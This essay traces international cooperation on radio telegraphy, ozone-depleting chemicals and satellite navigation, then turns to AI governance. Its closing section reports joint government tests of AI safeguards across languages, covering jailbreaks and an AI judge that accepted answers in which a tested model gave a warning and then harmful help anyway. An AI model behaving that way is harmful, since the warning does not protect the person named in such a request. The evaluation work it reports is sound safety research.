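In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a ship with German radio equipment. According to Waterbury's *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), a Marconi station near the Isle of Wight answered the ship but refused to take a message once it found that the equipment was a rival's. The emperor then called an international conference, which Waterbury attended as a United States delegate.

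### The Berlin conferences

Nine delegations met in Berlin in August 1903. Germany proposed that every coast station should serve every ship, whatever equipment it carried. It also wanted to exclude companies from non-member countries if they refused messages from ships with other equipment.

The minutes, which Neilson translated as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1904), contain most of the arguments that came up again over the next decade. Luigi Solari, an Italian naval lieutenant, said receivers differed too much for reliable communication between systems and proposed that everyone temporarily adopt the best one. He denied having a fixed preference but praised Marconi's experiments at length. Another Italian wanted to admit only systems that met a standard of range and reliability, and to have an international commission judge them. The French delegate, Bordelongue,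 asked what counted as good working and who would decide. He preferred to let each government choose its own equipment, as governments had done with the telegraph.

J. C. Lamb, representing Britain, said that his government had no legal power over messages to ships beyond its territorial waters. He also thought it unfair to make a company open an expensive network to every competitor without compensation, and suggested a higher charge for messages from rival equipment. His concern about fairness was reasonable, since a company that must share its stations on equal terms has less reason to build them, but the surcharge would also have preserved part of Marconi's advantage.

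Seven delegations supported the German proposal, and Britain and Italy did not. According to Waterbury, Italy had signed a 14-year contract with Marconi. Germany, France and Russia mostly bought from Marconi's competitors, so their defence of open competition also helped their own suppliers. Britain's legal objection disappeared in 1904, when Parliament gave the Post Office control over radio within the United Kingdom.

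Twenty-seven states came to the second Berlin conference in October 1906. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) describes the central dispute over Article 3, which required coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. The American delegates answered the technical objection by pointing out that their navy was using eight different systems together. The British opposed the article to the end and hinted that they might leave. The conference adopted the article but let a government exempt particular coast stations if it opened others in the same area that met the public's needs. Seventeen states declared that they would not use this exemption. Italy made its ratification conditional on an agreement with Marconi.

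The Americans then asked for the same duty between ships. In 1903 they had opposed this because nobody could enforce it on the high seas. By 1906 they had collected cases of Marconi operators refusing or obstructing messages, including one about a vessel damaged in a storm. The chief British delegate promised to fight the proposal "tooth and nail". The Italians said they agreed with it but could not support it because of their contract. The conference approved the duty in a supplementary agreement, which Britain and Italy did not sign. It also rejected Britain's surcharge.

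Howeth, an American naval officer, flatters the American delegation in his account. But the Italian admission is strong evidence that commercial commitments, not just technical doubts, motivated the opposition.

The convention also gave distress calls priority and used the bureau in Berne to distribute information about radio stations. It limited an empire to six votes for itself and its colonies combined. The telegraph union, which gave each member one vote, had not anticipated that empires would claim extra votes through their colonies.

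### The Senate, the Titanic and London

In January 1908 the United States Senate held hearings on the Berlin convention. John Griggs, a former attorney general and now president of Marconi's American company, argued that the treaty would take the company's property for its competitors' use, while German manufacturers contributed nothing. The National Electric Signaling Company, an American competitor, also opposed the treaty to protect its patents. Army and navy officials replied that without the treaty, stations could refuse any message, however urgent. The senators shelved the treaty.

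The US Senate ratified the Berlin convention before the Titanic sank, though people often credit the sinking with changing senators' minds. In late 1911 the convention's members withdrew their invitation to the United States for the next conference, in London, because it had not ratified. Howeth recounts that the Senate committee reopened the matter on 21 February 1912 and needed only a few hours for its hearing. The Titanic sank on 15 April. Two days later the New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912) reported that the Senate had ratified the convention about two weeks earlier.

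The members gave up almost nothing by withdrawing the invitation. But if the United States stayed out, other governments would now revise the rules for its ships' messages to foreign coasts without it. American business interests had also lost influence in Congress after the 1910 elections, so the withdrawal may not have been the only reason for the change. Still, the committee acted soon after it.

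The sinking of the Titanic had a clearer effect on US law. After the sinking, so many stations transmitted at once that false reports spread of the ship steaming to Halifax. The Herald reported that the disaster had overwhelmed opponents of radio regulation, and Congress passed a comprehensive radio law in August 1912.

The sinking of the Titanic in April 1912 also affected the London conference, which opened that June. The only radio operator on the Californian, a ship near the Titanic, had gone to bed before the first distress call. The new convention required certain ships to keep a continuous radio watch. It also confirmed the duty to exchange messages between different radio systems. The New York Times' *Thirty-one Signatories Soon Will Approve Convention* (1913) linked the absence of opposition to the delegates' fresh memory of the disaster.

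By 1912 Marconi also had less to lose from open exchange. The British Post Office had bought the company's British coast stations in 1909, and in 1911 Marconi's Belgian affiliate and its German rival Telefunken had formed a joint company to provide radio on German ships. At the 1912 London conference, Marconi announced that it had ended its old policy.

### What happened in war

The telegraph convention had been in force for less than six months when Prussia and Austria went to war in June 1866. Two years later, delegates from Prussia's new federation attended the telegraph union's next conference in Vienna, the Austrian capital.

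The union could survive wars partly because it put few limits on what governments did during them. The Dresden treaty had allowed each state to close a line temporarily and to refuse private messages contrary to law, morality or the public good. The 1865 convention preserved each government's right to stop any telegram it considered dangerous to its security, so wartime censorship did not breach the convention. A separate 1884 convention protected undersea cables but explicitly left countries at war free to act as they wished.

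The United States cut cables off Cuba during its war with Spain in 1898. Within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut the German cables through the English Channel. Britain and Germany had both belonged to the telegraph union for more than forty years. In peacetime each had gained from reaching the other's network and the countries beyond it. Once they were at war, Britain gained more by isolating Germany, despite their common tariffs and codes.

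The union held no full telegraph conference between 1908 and 1925. The members then met in Paris and revised the regulations. ITU's *International Telegraph Conference (Paris, 1925)* records that they annexed the revised regulations to the same convention they had signed at St Petersburg in 1875.

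## The Montreal Protocol and its rules for non-members

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Twenty-four states and the European Economic Community signed the treaty on its first day. It now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the phase-out at 99.5 per cent.

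The telegraph convention grew because each new member made the network more useful. When a treaty limits production, as the Montreal Protocol does, production can move to non-members, which also benefit from the ozone layer that members protect. The Protocol's negotiators responded by restricting trade with non-members and giving poorer states more time to comply, and later by paying those states to do so.

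### From research to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The European Community capped its capacity to make CFCs well above what its factories were producing. When governments began to negotiate a treaty, the United States and its allies proposed a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, and the Community proposed a worldwide cap on capacity. Each side wanted the others to adopt the rule it already followed. They could not agree, so the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985 committed its parties to do research and exchange data but did not require them to cut CFCs.

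Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the first cuts in Montreal on 16 September 1987 and have added to them since.

| Year and place | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| **1985, Vienna** | Research and exchange of data, no cuts |
| **1987, Montreal** | CFCs: a freeze at the 1986 level from 1989, a cut of 20 per cent from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. Halons, used in fire extinguishers: a freeze from 1992 |
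| **1990, London** | An end to CFCs and halons by 2000, more chemicals on the list, and a fund for developing countries |
| **1992, Copenhagen** | In rich countries, an end to halons by 1994 and to CFCs by 1996. Limits on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs |
| **1997, Montreal** | Licences for imports and exports of the listed chemicals |
| **1999, Beijing** | Limits on the production of HCFCs, and one more chemical on the list |
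| **2016, Kigali** | Cuts of 80 to 85 per cent by 2047 in HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) during the talks, called the Montreal Protocol a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express's *Climate action whose time is here*. Its voting rules make strengthening easier. The parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds majority, and the change binds even those that voted against it. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified one such amendment, the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

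The 1987 text also had a minimum-participation clause, which meant that no state was bound until enough had joined. Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if by then at least eleven states had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The consumption test mattered more than the number of ratifications, since eleven small countries could have achieved almost nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union, still Cold War rivals, both ratified in 1988, and the treaty took effect on time.

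### Closing the market to outsiders

The Protocol limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 20 and exports 50 therefore consumes 70. If the treaty had limited production alone, members could have closed their factories and imported CFCs from non-members.

The original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, gave members one year from the treaty's start to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing members could no longer export the chemicals to non-members either. Rich members still could, but those exports counted toward their own consumption quotas. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-members. The list adopted in 1991 included refrigerators and car air conditioners.

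The parties also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC. They dropped the idea after experts advised that it was impractical.

The parties could exempt a non-party from the import bans if they found, at a meeting, that it was keeping to the limits and reporting its data. The bans therefore penalized countries for making and using CFCs freely.

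The import ban applied from January 1990, when China, India and South Korea were all still outside the protocol, but no large state stayed out long enough to suffer much from it. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in February 1992, before the ban on listed products took effect. Barrett (2008) therefore slightly overstates the case in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* by saying that the trade restrictions never had to be imposed because the threat was enough. The parties have kept trade restrictions for HFCs too, and from 2033 members of the Kigali Amendment may not trade HFCs with states outside it.

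### What China and India asked for

The 1987 text allowed a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person to delay every cut by ten years and to increase its use up to that level in the meantime. Americans then used more than a kilogram each.

This allowance was large enough to undo the treaty. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people, and at 0.3 kilograms per person they would have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs when it first refused to join, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

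China and India both argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay to repair it. China proposed an international fund in 1989. India also wanted access to the substitutes, whose patents belonged to Western companies, and wanted its obligations to depend on getting that access. The United States opposed a new fund until shortly before the London meeting of June 1990, then accepted one on condition that it set no precedent for other treaties.

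The London amendment created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory needs different pumps for a new gas, the Fund pays for the pumps but not for a larger factory. Rich countries contribute according to the UN scale of assessments, which is based mainly on national income. A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money, and a decision needs a majority in each group. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined.

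India did not get the full guarantee it wanted. Under the amended text, developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon" money and technology from the rich ones. A country that does not receive them can notify the other parties, who must decide what to do before treating it as a violator. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both the Fund and the list of banned products were in place by then, so it is not possible to tell from the dates which mattered more.

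Members had paid $2.27 billion into the Fund by July 2007. During the November 2026 talks in Kigali, allAfrica reported a technical panel's estimate that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The total for the previous three years was a record $965 million. Developing countries now have to cut HFCs with less help, while the trade ban that would punish states for staying outside is still years away.

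### Why so few states would restrain themselves

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models the underlying problem. Each state chooses whether to hold back or carry on as before. If *z* states hold back, each of them gets *dz* − *c*, where *d* is its benefit from each state's restraint and *c* is the cost of holding back. A state that carries on gets *bz*, where *b* is its benefit from each state's restraint, and avoids the cost.

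Suppose there are ten identical states, and each one that holds back loses 5 units but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. No state would hold back alone, since it would lose 5 to gain 2. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 10 × 2 − 5 = 15.

The only stable coalition has three members, each of which gets 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. If one left, the other two would each get 2 × 2 − 5 = −1, so they would leave too, and the first state would lose its gain of 1. A fourth state would get 4 × 2 − 5 = 3 by joining, but it already gets 3 × 2 = 6 outside. The ten states gain a total of 45, compared with 150 under full cooperation.

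In general, the coalition stops growing at the smallest whole number of members above *c*/*d*, here 5/2. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) point out in *Coercive Trade Agrements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that with these values it would have three members even if there were 200 states.

Barrett concludes that such agreements attract nearly every state only when the total gain from cooperating is small. If each state loses 19 from restraint instead of 5, the same rule gives a coalition of all ten states, but each gains only 10 × 2 − 19 = 1, for a total of 10.

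### How trade restrictions change the result

Now suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, which lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5 per member. If *k* other states have already joined, a state gets 2(*k* + 1) − 5 by joining and 2*k* − 0.5*k* by staying out.

| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff outside, free trade | Payoff outside, restricted trade |
|---|---|---|---|
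| **3** | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| **5** | 7 | 10 | 7.5 |
| **6** | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| **7** | 11 | 14 | 10.5 |
| **9** | 15 | 18 | 13.5 |

Under free trade, staying out is always worth 3 more than joining. With trade restrictions, this advantage shrinks as members join. It disappears when six states are in, and from the tipping point of seven, every further state gains by joining. The restrictions do not create a treaty by themselves, because if only three states have joined, a fourth still prefers to stay out. They make the restraint game resemble the standards game, with one stable outcome in which few states join and a better one in which all do.

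The table also shows that trade restrictions reduce the payment needed to persuade a state to join. Once five states have joined, a sixth would need a payment of more than 3 under free trade, but only a little more than 0.5 with restrictions. This may be why a fairly modest Fund was enough to persuade China and India to join.

The restrictions may also hurt members, perhaps because outsiders retaliate. If each member loses 0.5 for every state outside, the tipping point rises from seven to eight. Barrett and Dannenberg get the same kind of result in general form, and find that when retaliation is possible, the tipping point is always more than half of the other states.

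A minimum-participation clause can get a treaty past the tipping point. If the ten states agree that nobody is bound until eight have ratified, a state risks nothing by signing early. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five students in Germany, using the same cost of 5 and benefit of 2. Each group could keep trade separate from the common good or link the two. In one version, a single vote was enough to link them, and players could then choose whether to cooperate. In the other, linking needed as many votes as the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to cooperate.

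When trade was worth relatively little, all 20 groups tried linking under the single-vote rule, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the majority rule, only about three-quarters tried, but those groups succeeded, partly because the experiment did not allow players who voted to link to cheat. Real governments can cheat, so the experiment is stronger evidence that such clauses help start an agreement than that they help keep one.

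### Other reasons for its success

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were unusually easy to regulate, as Barrett acknowledges in a footnote to his 2008 article. The harm was large, the cost of substitutes was modest, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the scientific consensus was strong and that the danger, skin cancer, was easy to explain.

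For rich countries the benefits may have been enough. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the original cuts would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, even if no other country acted. Most of that benefit was the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far into the next century, so it depends heavily on how one values a future life, but the costs were so much lower that the benefits would still exceed them under most other assumptions. Unlike a state in the ten-state example, the United States did not stand to lose by acting alone, and Barrett accepts in his 1998 paper that every industrial country would have wanted a ban regardless of what others did. In his account, the hard part was making the treaty attractive to poorer states and stopping production from moving to them.

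Industry also helped. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. It expected new rules at home and wanted its European competitors to face them too. Only a few companies made CFCs in large quantities, so governments had few to persuade or supervise.

The order of events weakens two of these explanations, cheap substitutes and clear science. In 1987 nobody sold a replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators on a commercial scale. Chemical companies invested in one once they could expect the treaty to create a market for it, so cheap substitutes were partly a result of the agreement. Researchers published the decisive evidence that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole only after the signing in Montreal. That evidence can explain why governments moved from halving CFCs to ending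 them, and why DuPont decided in 1988 to stop making them, but not why governments reached the first agreement.

Low costs and good science do less to explain why India gave up an industry it had planned to expand. Wagner (2016) used the dates on which governments ratified the Protocol to try to measure how states influenced each other's decisions to join. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the result as showing that early members caused others to join because of the trade restrictions. This evidence is useful, but it relies on a model to separate the influence of earlier members from everything else that made membership more attractive at the time, including better substitutes and the Fund. The most plausible account is that rich countries acted because it was in their own interest, while trade restrictions and funding together brought in most of the rest.

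### What would carry over to AI

Some of these conditions hold for AI. A small number of companies make the most advanced chips and train the frontier models, so governments again have few producers to supervise. Governments can also stop chips at a border, as they can cylinders of refrigerant. But denying chips to outsiders resembles the Protocol's trade ban only if a state can regain access by following the rules.

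Software is harder to exclude. The parties gave up on restricting imports of goods made using CFCs because they could not trace the chemical in the finished product. An importer would similarly struggle to tell whether an unapproved AI model had helped write a program.

The Protocol's members could also check one another's emissions from a distance. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. KT Press reports a similar gap today between the emissions governments declare for HFC-23, a by-product of chemical factories, and what monitoring stations detect. AI training can't be monitored this way because it releases no gas that would reveal it abroad.

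The commercial incentives differ as well. DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another and keep its customers, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell. Researchers also disagree about how large the worst risks from AI are, so governments have no estimate of the harm that makes the cost of restraint look as small as it did for CFCs. An AI treaty that begins with only some states can copy the minimum-participation clause, but a high threshold helps only if enough governments already want the treaty.

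The most important difference between ozone-depleting chemicals and AI is their military value. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, and CFCs to clean electronics, but no government expected to lose a war because a rival kept using them. The ten-year delay for developing countries was acceptable for the same reason. A poor country that kept using CFCs damaged the ozone layer but did not threaten its neighbours. Allowing a rival ten years of unrestricted AI development could give it a military advantage.

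In the ten-state example, once nine states have joined, the tenth gets 15 by joining and 13.5 by staying out. If staying out also gives it a military lead worth more than 1.5, it will not join. The other nine then have to fear that lead as well as bear the burden of restraint, which gives them a reason to leave too.

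## Galileo, BeiDou and the exclusion of a partner

Under the Montreal Protocol, an outsider could escape the trade restrictions by joining or by keeping to the limits. The European Union, by contrast, made China a partner in its satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2003, but by 2007 had excluded it from the body that ran the project. Meanwhile, China expanded its own small system, BeiDou, and planned a military signal that overlapped with Galileo's. BeiDou became global in 2020. Even so, its civil signals now work together with those of Galileo and the American Global Positioning System (GPS).

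### How satellite navigation works

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver calculates its distance from the satellite from how long the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a timing error that small puts the distance off by about 300 metres. A receiver with a perfect clock would need three satellites to find its three coordinates. Real receivers have cheap, slightly inaccurate clocks, so they need a fourth satellite to solve for the clock error as well.

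Satellite navigation systems share a crowded part of the radio spectrum. Günter Hein, who helped design Galileo's signals, recalls in Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* that the only free gaps were 4 megahertz wide. Wider signals measure distance more precisely, so Galileo could match GPS only by using frequencies that were already partly occupied. Two systems are compatible if neither causes unacceptable interference to the other. They are interoperable if a receiver works better with both than with one alone. Between tall buildings, for instance, a receiver may pick up too few GPS satellites to calculate its position, but enough satellites from the two systems combined.

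### Why the United States objected

The United States already offered civil GPS signals for free, and American analysts asked why Europe would pay billions of euros for a second system. The European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009) lists economic and technological motives, as well as the political aim of giving Europe an independent capability. According to *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*, Washington first tried to have Galileo postponed. After European leaders approved the project in March 2002, Washington instead emphasised the risk of interference with GPS.

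The hardest question was which frequencies the encrypted signals would use. Galileo was to have a Public Regulated Service for police, emergency services and armed forces, while GPS was getting a new military signal called M-code. France wanted both on the same frequencies. As SpaceNews explained in June 2006, both would have worked normally and the overlap would have broken no international rule, but in a war American forces could not have jammed Galileo's encrypted signal without jamming their own. Washington said this would make cooperation impossible, and Europe moved its signal, implicitly accepting that the United States could jam Galileo and go on using GPS. The two sides signed an agreement in June 2004.

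By then China had joined Galileo. The United States also objected to Europe sharing satellite navigation technology with China, because it can guide missiles as well as lorries.

### What China joined and what it paid

The EU and China signed their agreement in Beijing on 30 October 2003. The text, published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Co-operation Agreement On a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), covers research, manufacturing, technical standards and radio frequencies. It left the encrypted service to a separate agreement. It welcomed a Chinese member into the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the temporary body managing development, but did not promise it a seat in any successor. The European Commission had proposed a successor three months before the signing.

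The parties were to settle disputes by "friendly consultations", and either could leave with three months' notice. They began cooperating without waiting for the agreement to enter into force, and it was still not in force in August 2007. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) gives no date of entry into force.

The figure usually given for China's contribution to Galileo, 200 million euros, was a pledge. In a July 2005 announcement carried by Times Higher Education, the Joint Undertaking divided it into 70 million for development and 130 million for deployment. *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* gives a total of at least 230 million, which does not match the Joint Undertaking's figures.

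China's National Remote Sensing Centre joined the Joint Undertaking in October 2004 and paid 5 million euros into its capital. According to FlightGlobal, this entrance fee was part of the 70 million for development. The rest was for contracts with Chinese companies, and the European Court of Auditors found that it was "not mobilised in full". It is unclear how much China spent altogether, but SpaceNews reported that it planned to spend almost all of the 200 million at home, on ground stations and its own navigation industry, so little of the money would have come under European control.

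### How China lost its place

The EU closed the Joint Undertaking at the end of 2006 and transferred its work to the European GNSS (global navigation satellite system) Supervisory Authority, and China's shareholding lapsed. European transport ministers did not want China in the new authority because it would help oversee the encrypted service. "We cannot let them join the Supervisory Authority," one European official told SpaceNews. An Israeli company lost its shareholding in the same way, so the rule applied to outsiders in general, not just China.

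Under the original plan, private companies would have paid at least two-thirds of the cost of deploying Galileo and then run the system as a business. Talks with them stalled in early 2007, and EU governments decided to fund deployment entirely from the Community budget. This left no obvious role for the 130 million euros that China had pledged for that phase.

The 2003 agreement did not prevent these decisions, but they damaged relations. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* reports that Gongling Sun, the European representative of a Chinese state space company, said at a later meeting, "we were invited, and then we were uninvited". A Commission official at the meeting acknowledged that China had also taken less part in other EU research after the decisions.

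### A signal on top of Europe's

In the spring of 2006, with the shareholding due to expire that December, Chinese officials told European governments about a planned global system called Compass, the next generation of BeiDou. It would have 24 satellites in medium orbits, like GPS and Galileo, and its encrypted signal would use the same frequencies as Galileo's Public Regulated Service. China had adopted the abandoned French plan, which put Europe in the position the United States had been in.

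| | Separate frequencies | Overlapping frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| **Peacetime** | Both signals work | Both signals work |
| **Europe jams China's signal** | Europe keeps its own | Europe loses its own too |
| **China jams Europe's signal** | China keeps its own | China loses its own too |

The same logic protects the spy satellites in Fearon's example. Overlap protects whichever side is more likely to have its signal jammed. Europe also worried about revenue. The companies then hoping to run Galileo needed 600 million euros a year and expected about a fifth of Galileo's income to come from governments using the encrypted service. Those governments would value the service less if they could not jam an enemy's access to China's signal without also jamming their own.

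Europe had little to bargain with. It had given way to the United States partly because most of the NATO members planning to use M-code were European, but it had no similar leverage over China. According to SpaceNews, moving its own signal again would almost certainly have meant reopening the deal with Washington. In March 2009 a Chinese official told a conference in Munich that China hoped for an agreement before its next launch but "cannot wait". *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (Christian Science Monitor, 2009) also quotes a Chinese professor as saying that Europe would have to offer compensation and that China would not trade away a frequency with unique military advantages.

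### What the rule of first use could settle

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates frequencies partly on a first-come, first-served basis. An operator that files a request must start transmitting by a deadline, which was then seven years after the request, or lose its priority. Europe's most important deadlines fell in 2006. Mainly to meet them, Europe launched a test satellite, GIOVE-A, on 28 December 2005, and it began transmitting two weeks later. China launched the first medium-orbit Compass satellite in April 2007.

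GIOVE-A protected Europe's right to use the frequencies but did not make that right exclusive. The ITU's rule determines which system must give way when one interferes with another, but neither side claimed there would be interference, as SpaceNews pointed out when the EU turned to the ITU. Europe's complaint was about jamming in wartime, which no ITU rule covered.

The EU still called the overlap "unacceptable" in a 2010 presentation published by UNOOSA, the United Nations space office. At a September 2012 summit, the EU and China agreed to discuss the overlap in Paris that December under ITU procedures, according to GPS World's *EU to Meet with China on Nav Dispute*.

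### Civil signals that work together

Civil signals were easier to agree on because, as in the standards game, both sides gain from making similar choices. Similar signals make receivers cheaper to produce and give users of both systems better service.

Europe and the United States still needed years to agree, because they first had to decide how to measure interference. They agreed that neither system could weaken the other's signal, relative to background noise, by more than 0.1 decibels, or about 2.3 per cent. But the two delegations used different mathematical conventions, so their estimates of the same effect differed by up to 0.3 decibels, three times the limit. They needed several rounds of meetings to reconcile the estimates.

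Hein then arranged an informal meeting in Munich in 2005, without official minutes, to present an improved signal. By his account, the American engineers had planned to stay for a week but accepted the design after one day. Both sides formally adopted it in 2006. The new signal cut a typical tracking error from about 10 centimetres to 6. The two sides specified only how the signal's power should be spread across frequencies, leaving each free to produce that pattern in its own way.

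China later used this freedom to adopt the standard, which it had not helped to write, without paying for a licence. Two British engineers who had worked on the signals had filed patents on the design for Britain's defence ministry, and a company began asking manufacturers for royalties. In 2010, researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing published another way to produce the same pattern, and BeiDou adopted it. Chinese engineers said it performed equally well without the patent risk.

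The operators also meet in the International Committee on Global Navigation Satellite Systems, set up in 2005 with United Nations backing. They can compare plans and methods there, but the committee can't order any of them to change a signal. At its December 2008 meeting, the United States agreed with China on a few minor points, while Europe could not get China to move its encrypted signal, according to The Space Review's *Galileo and the Chinese*.

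China and the United States held their own talks on radio interference from 2007 to 2010, under ITU auspices, and began talks on civil cooperation in 2014, according to *International Cooperation*, a page on the US government's GPS website. On 4 December 2017 they declared GPS and BeiDou compatible and their civil signals interoperable, despite their different waveforms. GPS World's *US, China cooperate on interoperability for better civilian service* reprints the statement.

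The 2017 agreement required little trust because it covered only civil signals, and each government kept its encrypted signals separate and under its own control. Neither country became dependent on the other, since a phone that loses GPS can still use BeiDou. China's decision to build its own complete system may have made the agreement easier to reach.

### Would China have built BeiDou anyway?

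China had begun BeiDou before it joined Galileo. It launched two satellites in 2000 and a third in May 2003, and together they provided a regional service. In the 2003 agreement, the EU and China recognised the "advanced state" of this work and promised to promote frequencies for both systems, so the EU knew that its new partner was also a potential competitor.

China also had a military reason to continue. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* concludes that BeiDou's main purpose was to end the Chinese armed forces' reliance on GPS. Galileo could not have ended that reliance, because the 2003 agreement gave China no access to the encrypted service. Even with access, China would have depended on Europe instead of the United States. According to a European official in 2006, the Chinese saw Galileo as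 commercial business and Compass as a "strategic interest". Europe had made a similar choice when it built Galileo, although it was allied with the United States and could use civil GPS for free.

The exclusion may still have hastened BeiDou's expansion. China revealed its global plan in the months when its shareholding was about to lapse. Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, saw the overlapping signal as a calculated response to Europe's treatment of China. The timing fits, but a system of 24 satellites takes years to plan, so China had probably started before it knew it would lose its place.

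The overlap itself is easier to connect with China's exclusion from Galileo. If China had kept a share of Galileo's revenue, making the encrypted service less attractive would have cost it money. Exclusion removed that reason to hold back, although China might have accepted the loss even as a partner for the sake of its own military signal.

BeiDou began regional service across Asia and the Pacific in 2012 and reached global coverage in 2020. Payload's *GPS Faces Growing Competition from China's BeiDou* reports that in 2023 an American advisory board called GPS "substantially inferior" to BeiDou. Part of the board's job is to recommend improvements to GPS, so it had some reason to stress the gap.

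Unlike China, Britain did not build its own system after it left the EU and lost its part in Galileo's encrypted service. It studied the idea but dropped it in 2020. It had no satellites to build on, and as a close American ally it could rely on GPS. Exclusion is more likely to speed up a rival system when the excluded state has already started one and does not trust the alternatives, as was true of China with BeiDou and later with AI chips.

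## The international network of government AI evaluators

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that test AI models and compare their methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network does not set limits on AI or approve products. Its members are still working on the kind of problem that the GPS and Galileo engineers had to solve first, which was that two delegations calculated the same interference and got different answers.

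### From Seoul to a new name

In late 2023 Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were the Seoul signatories plus Kenya, except that Germany and Italy did not join separately from the EU.

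The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and gave the network its present name. UK ministers attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which also announced that Britain would become the network's coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

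The two most powerful members had already dropped "safety" from their own names earlier in 2025, when the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some of the network's work also changed. Its first guidance document, from 2026, mostly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out tests of their safeguards, which had been the subject of the second joint exercise.

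### The first two joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The exercise's main lesson, quoted in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The members translated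 more than 6,000 prompts. A third model then judged every answer, and native speakers graded them too.

On average, the human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report does not identify which model received which score. Answers in most languages were slightly less acceptable than those in English, and jailbreaks were the weakest area. On privacy, however, the English answers were less acceptable than those in several other languages.

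The judge model's ratings differed from the human graders' on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu answers and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin answers. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model gave a warning and then harmful help anyway. For example, one prompt asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named person's hair, and the tested model explained how to do it and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

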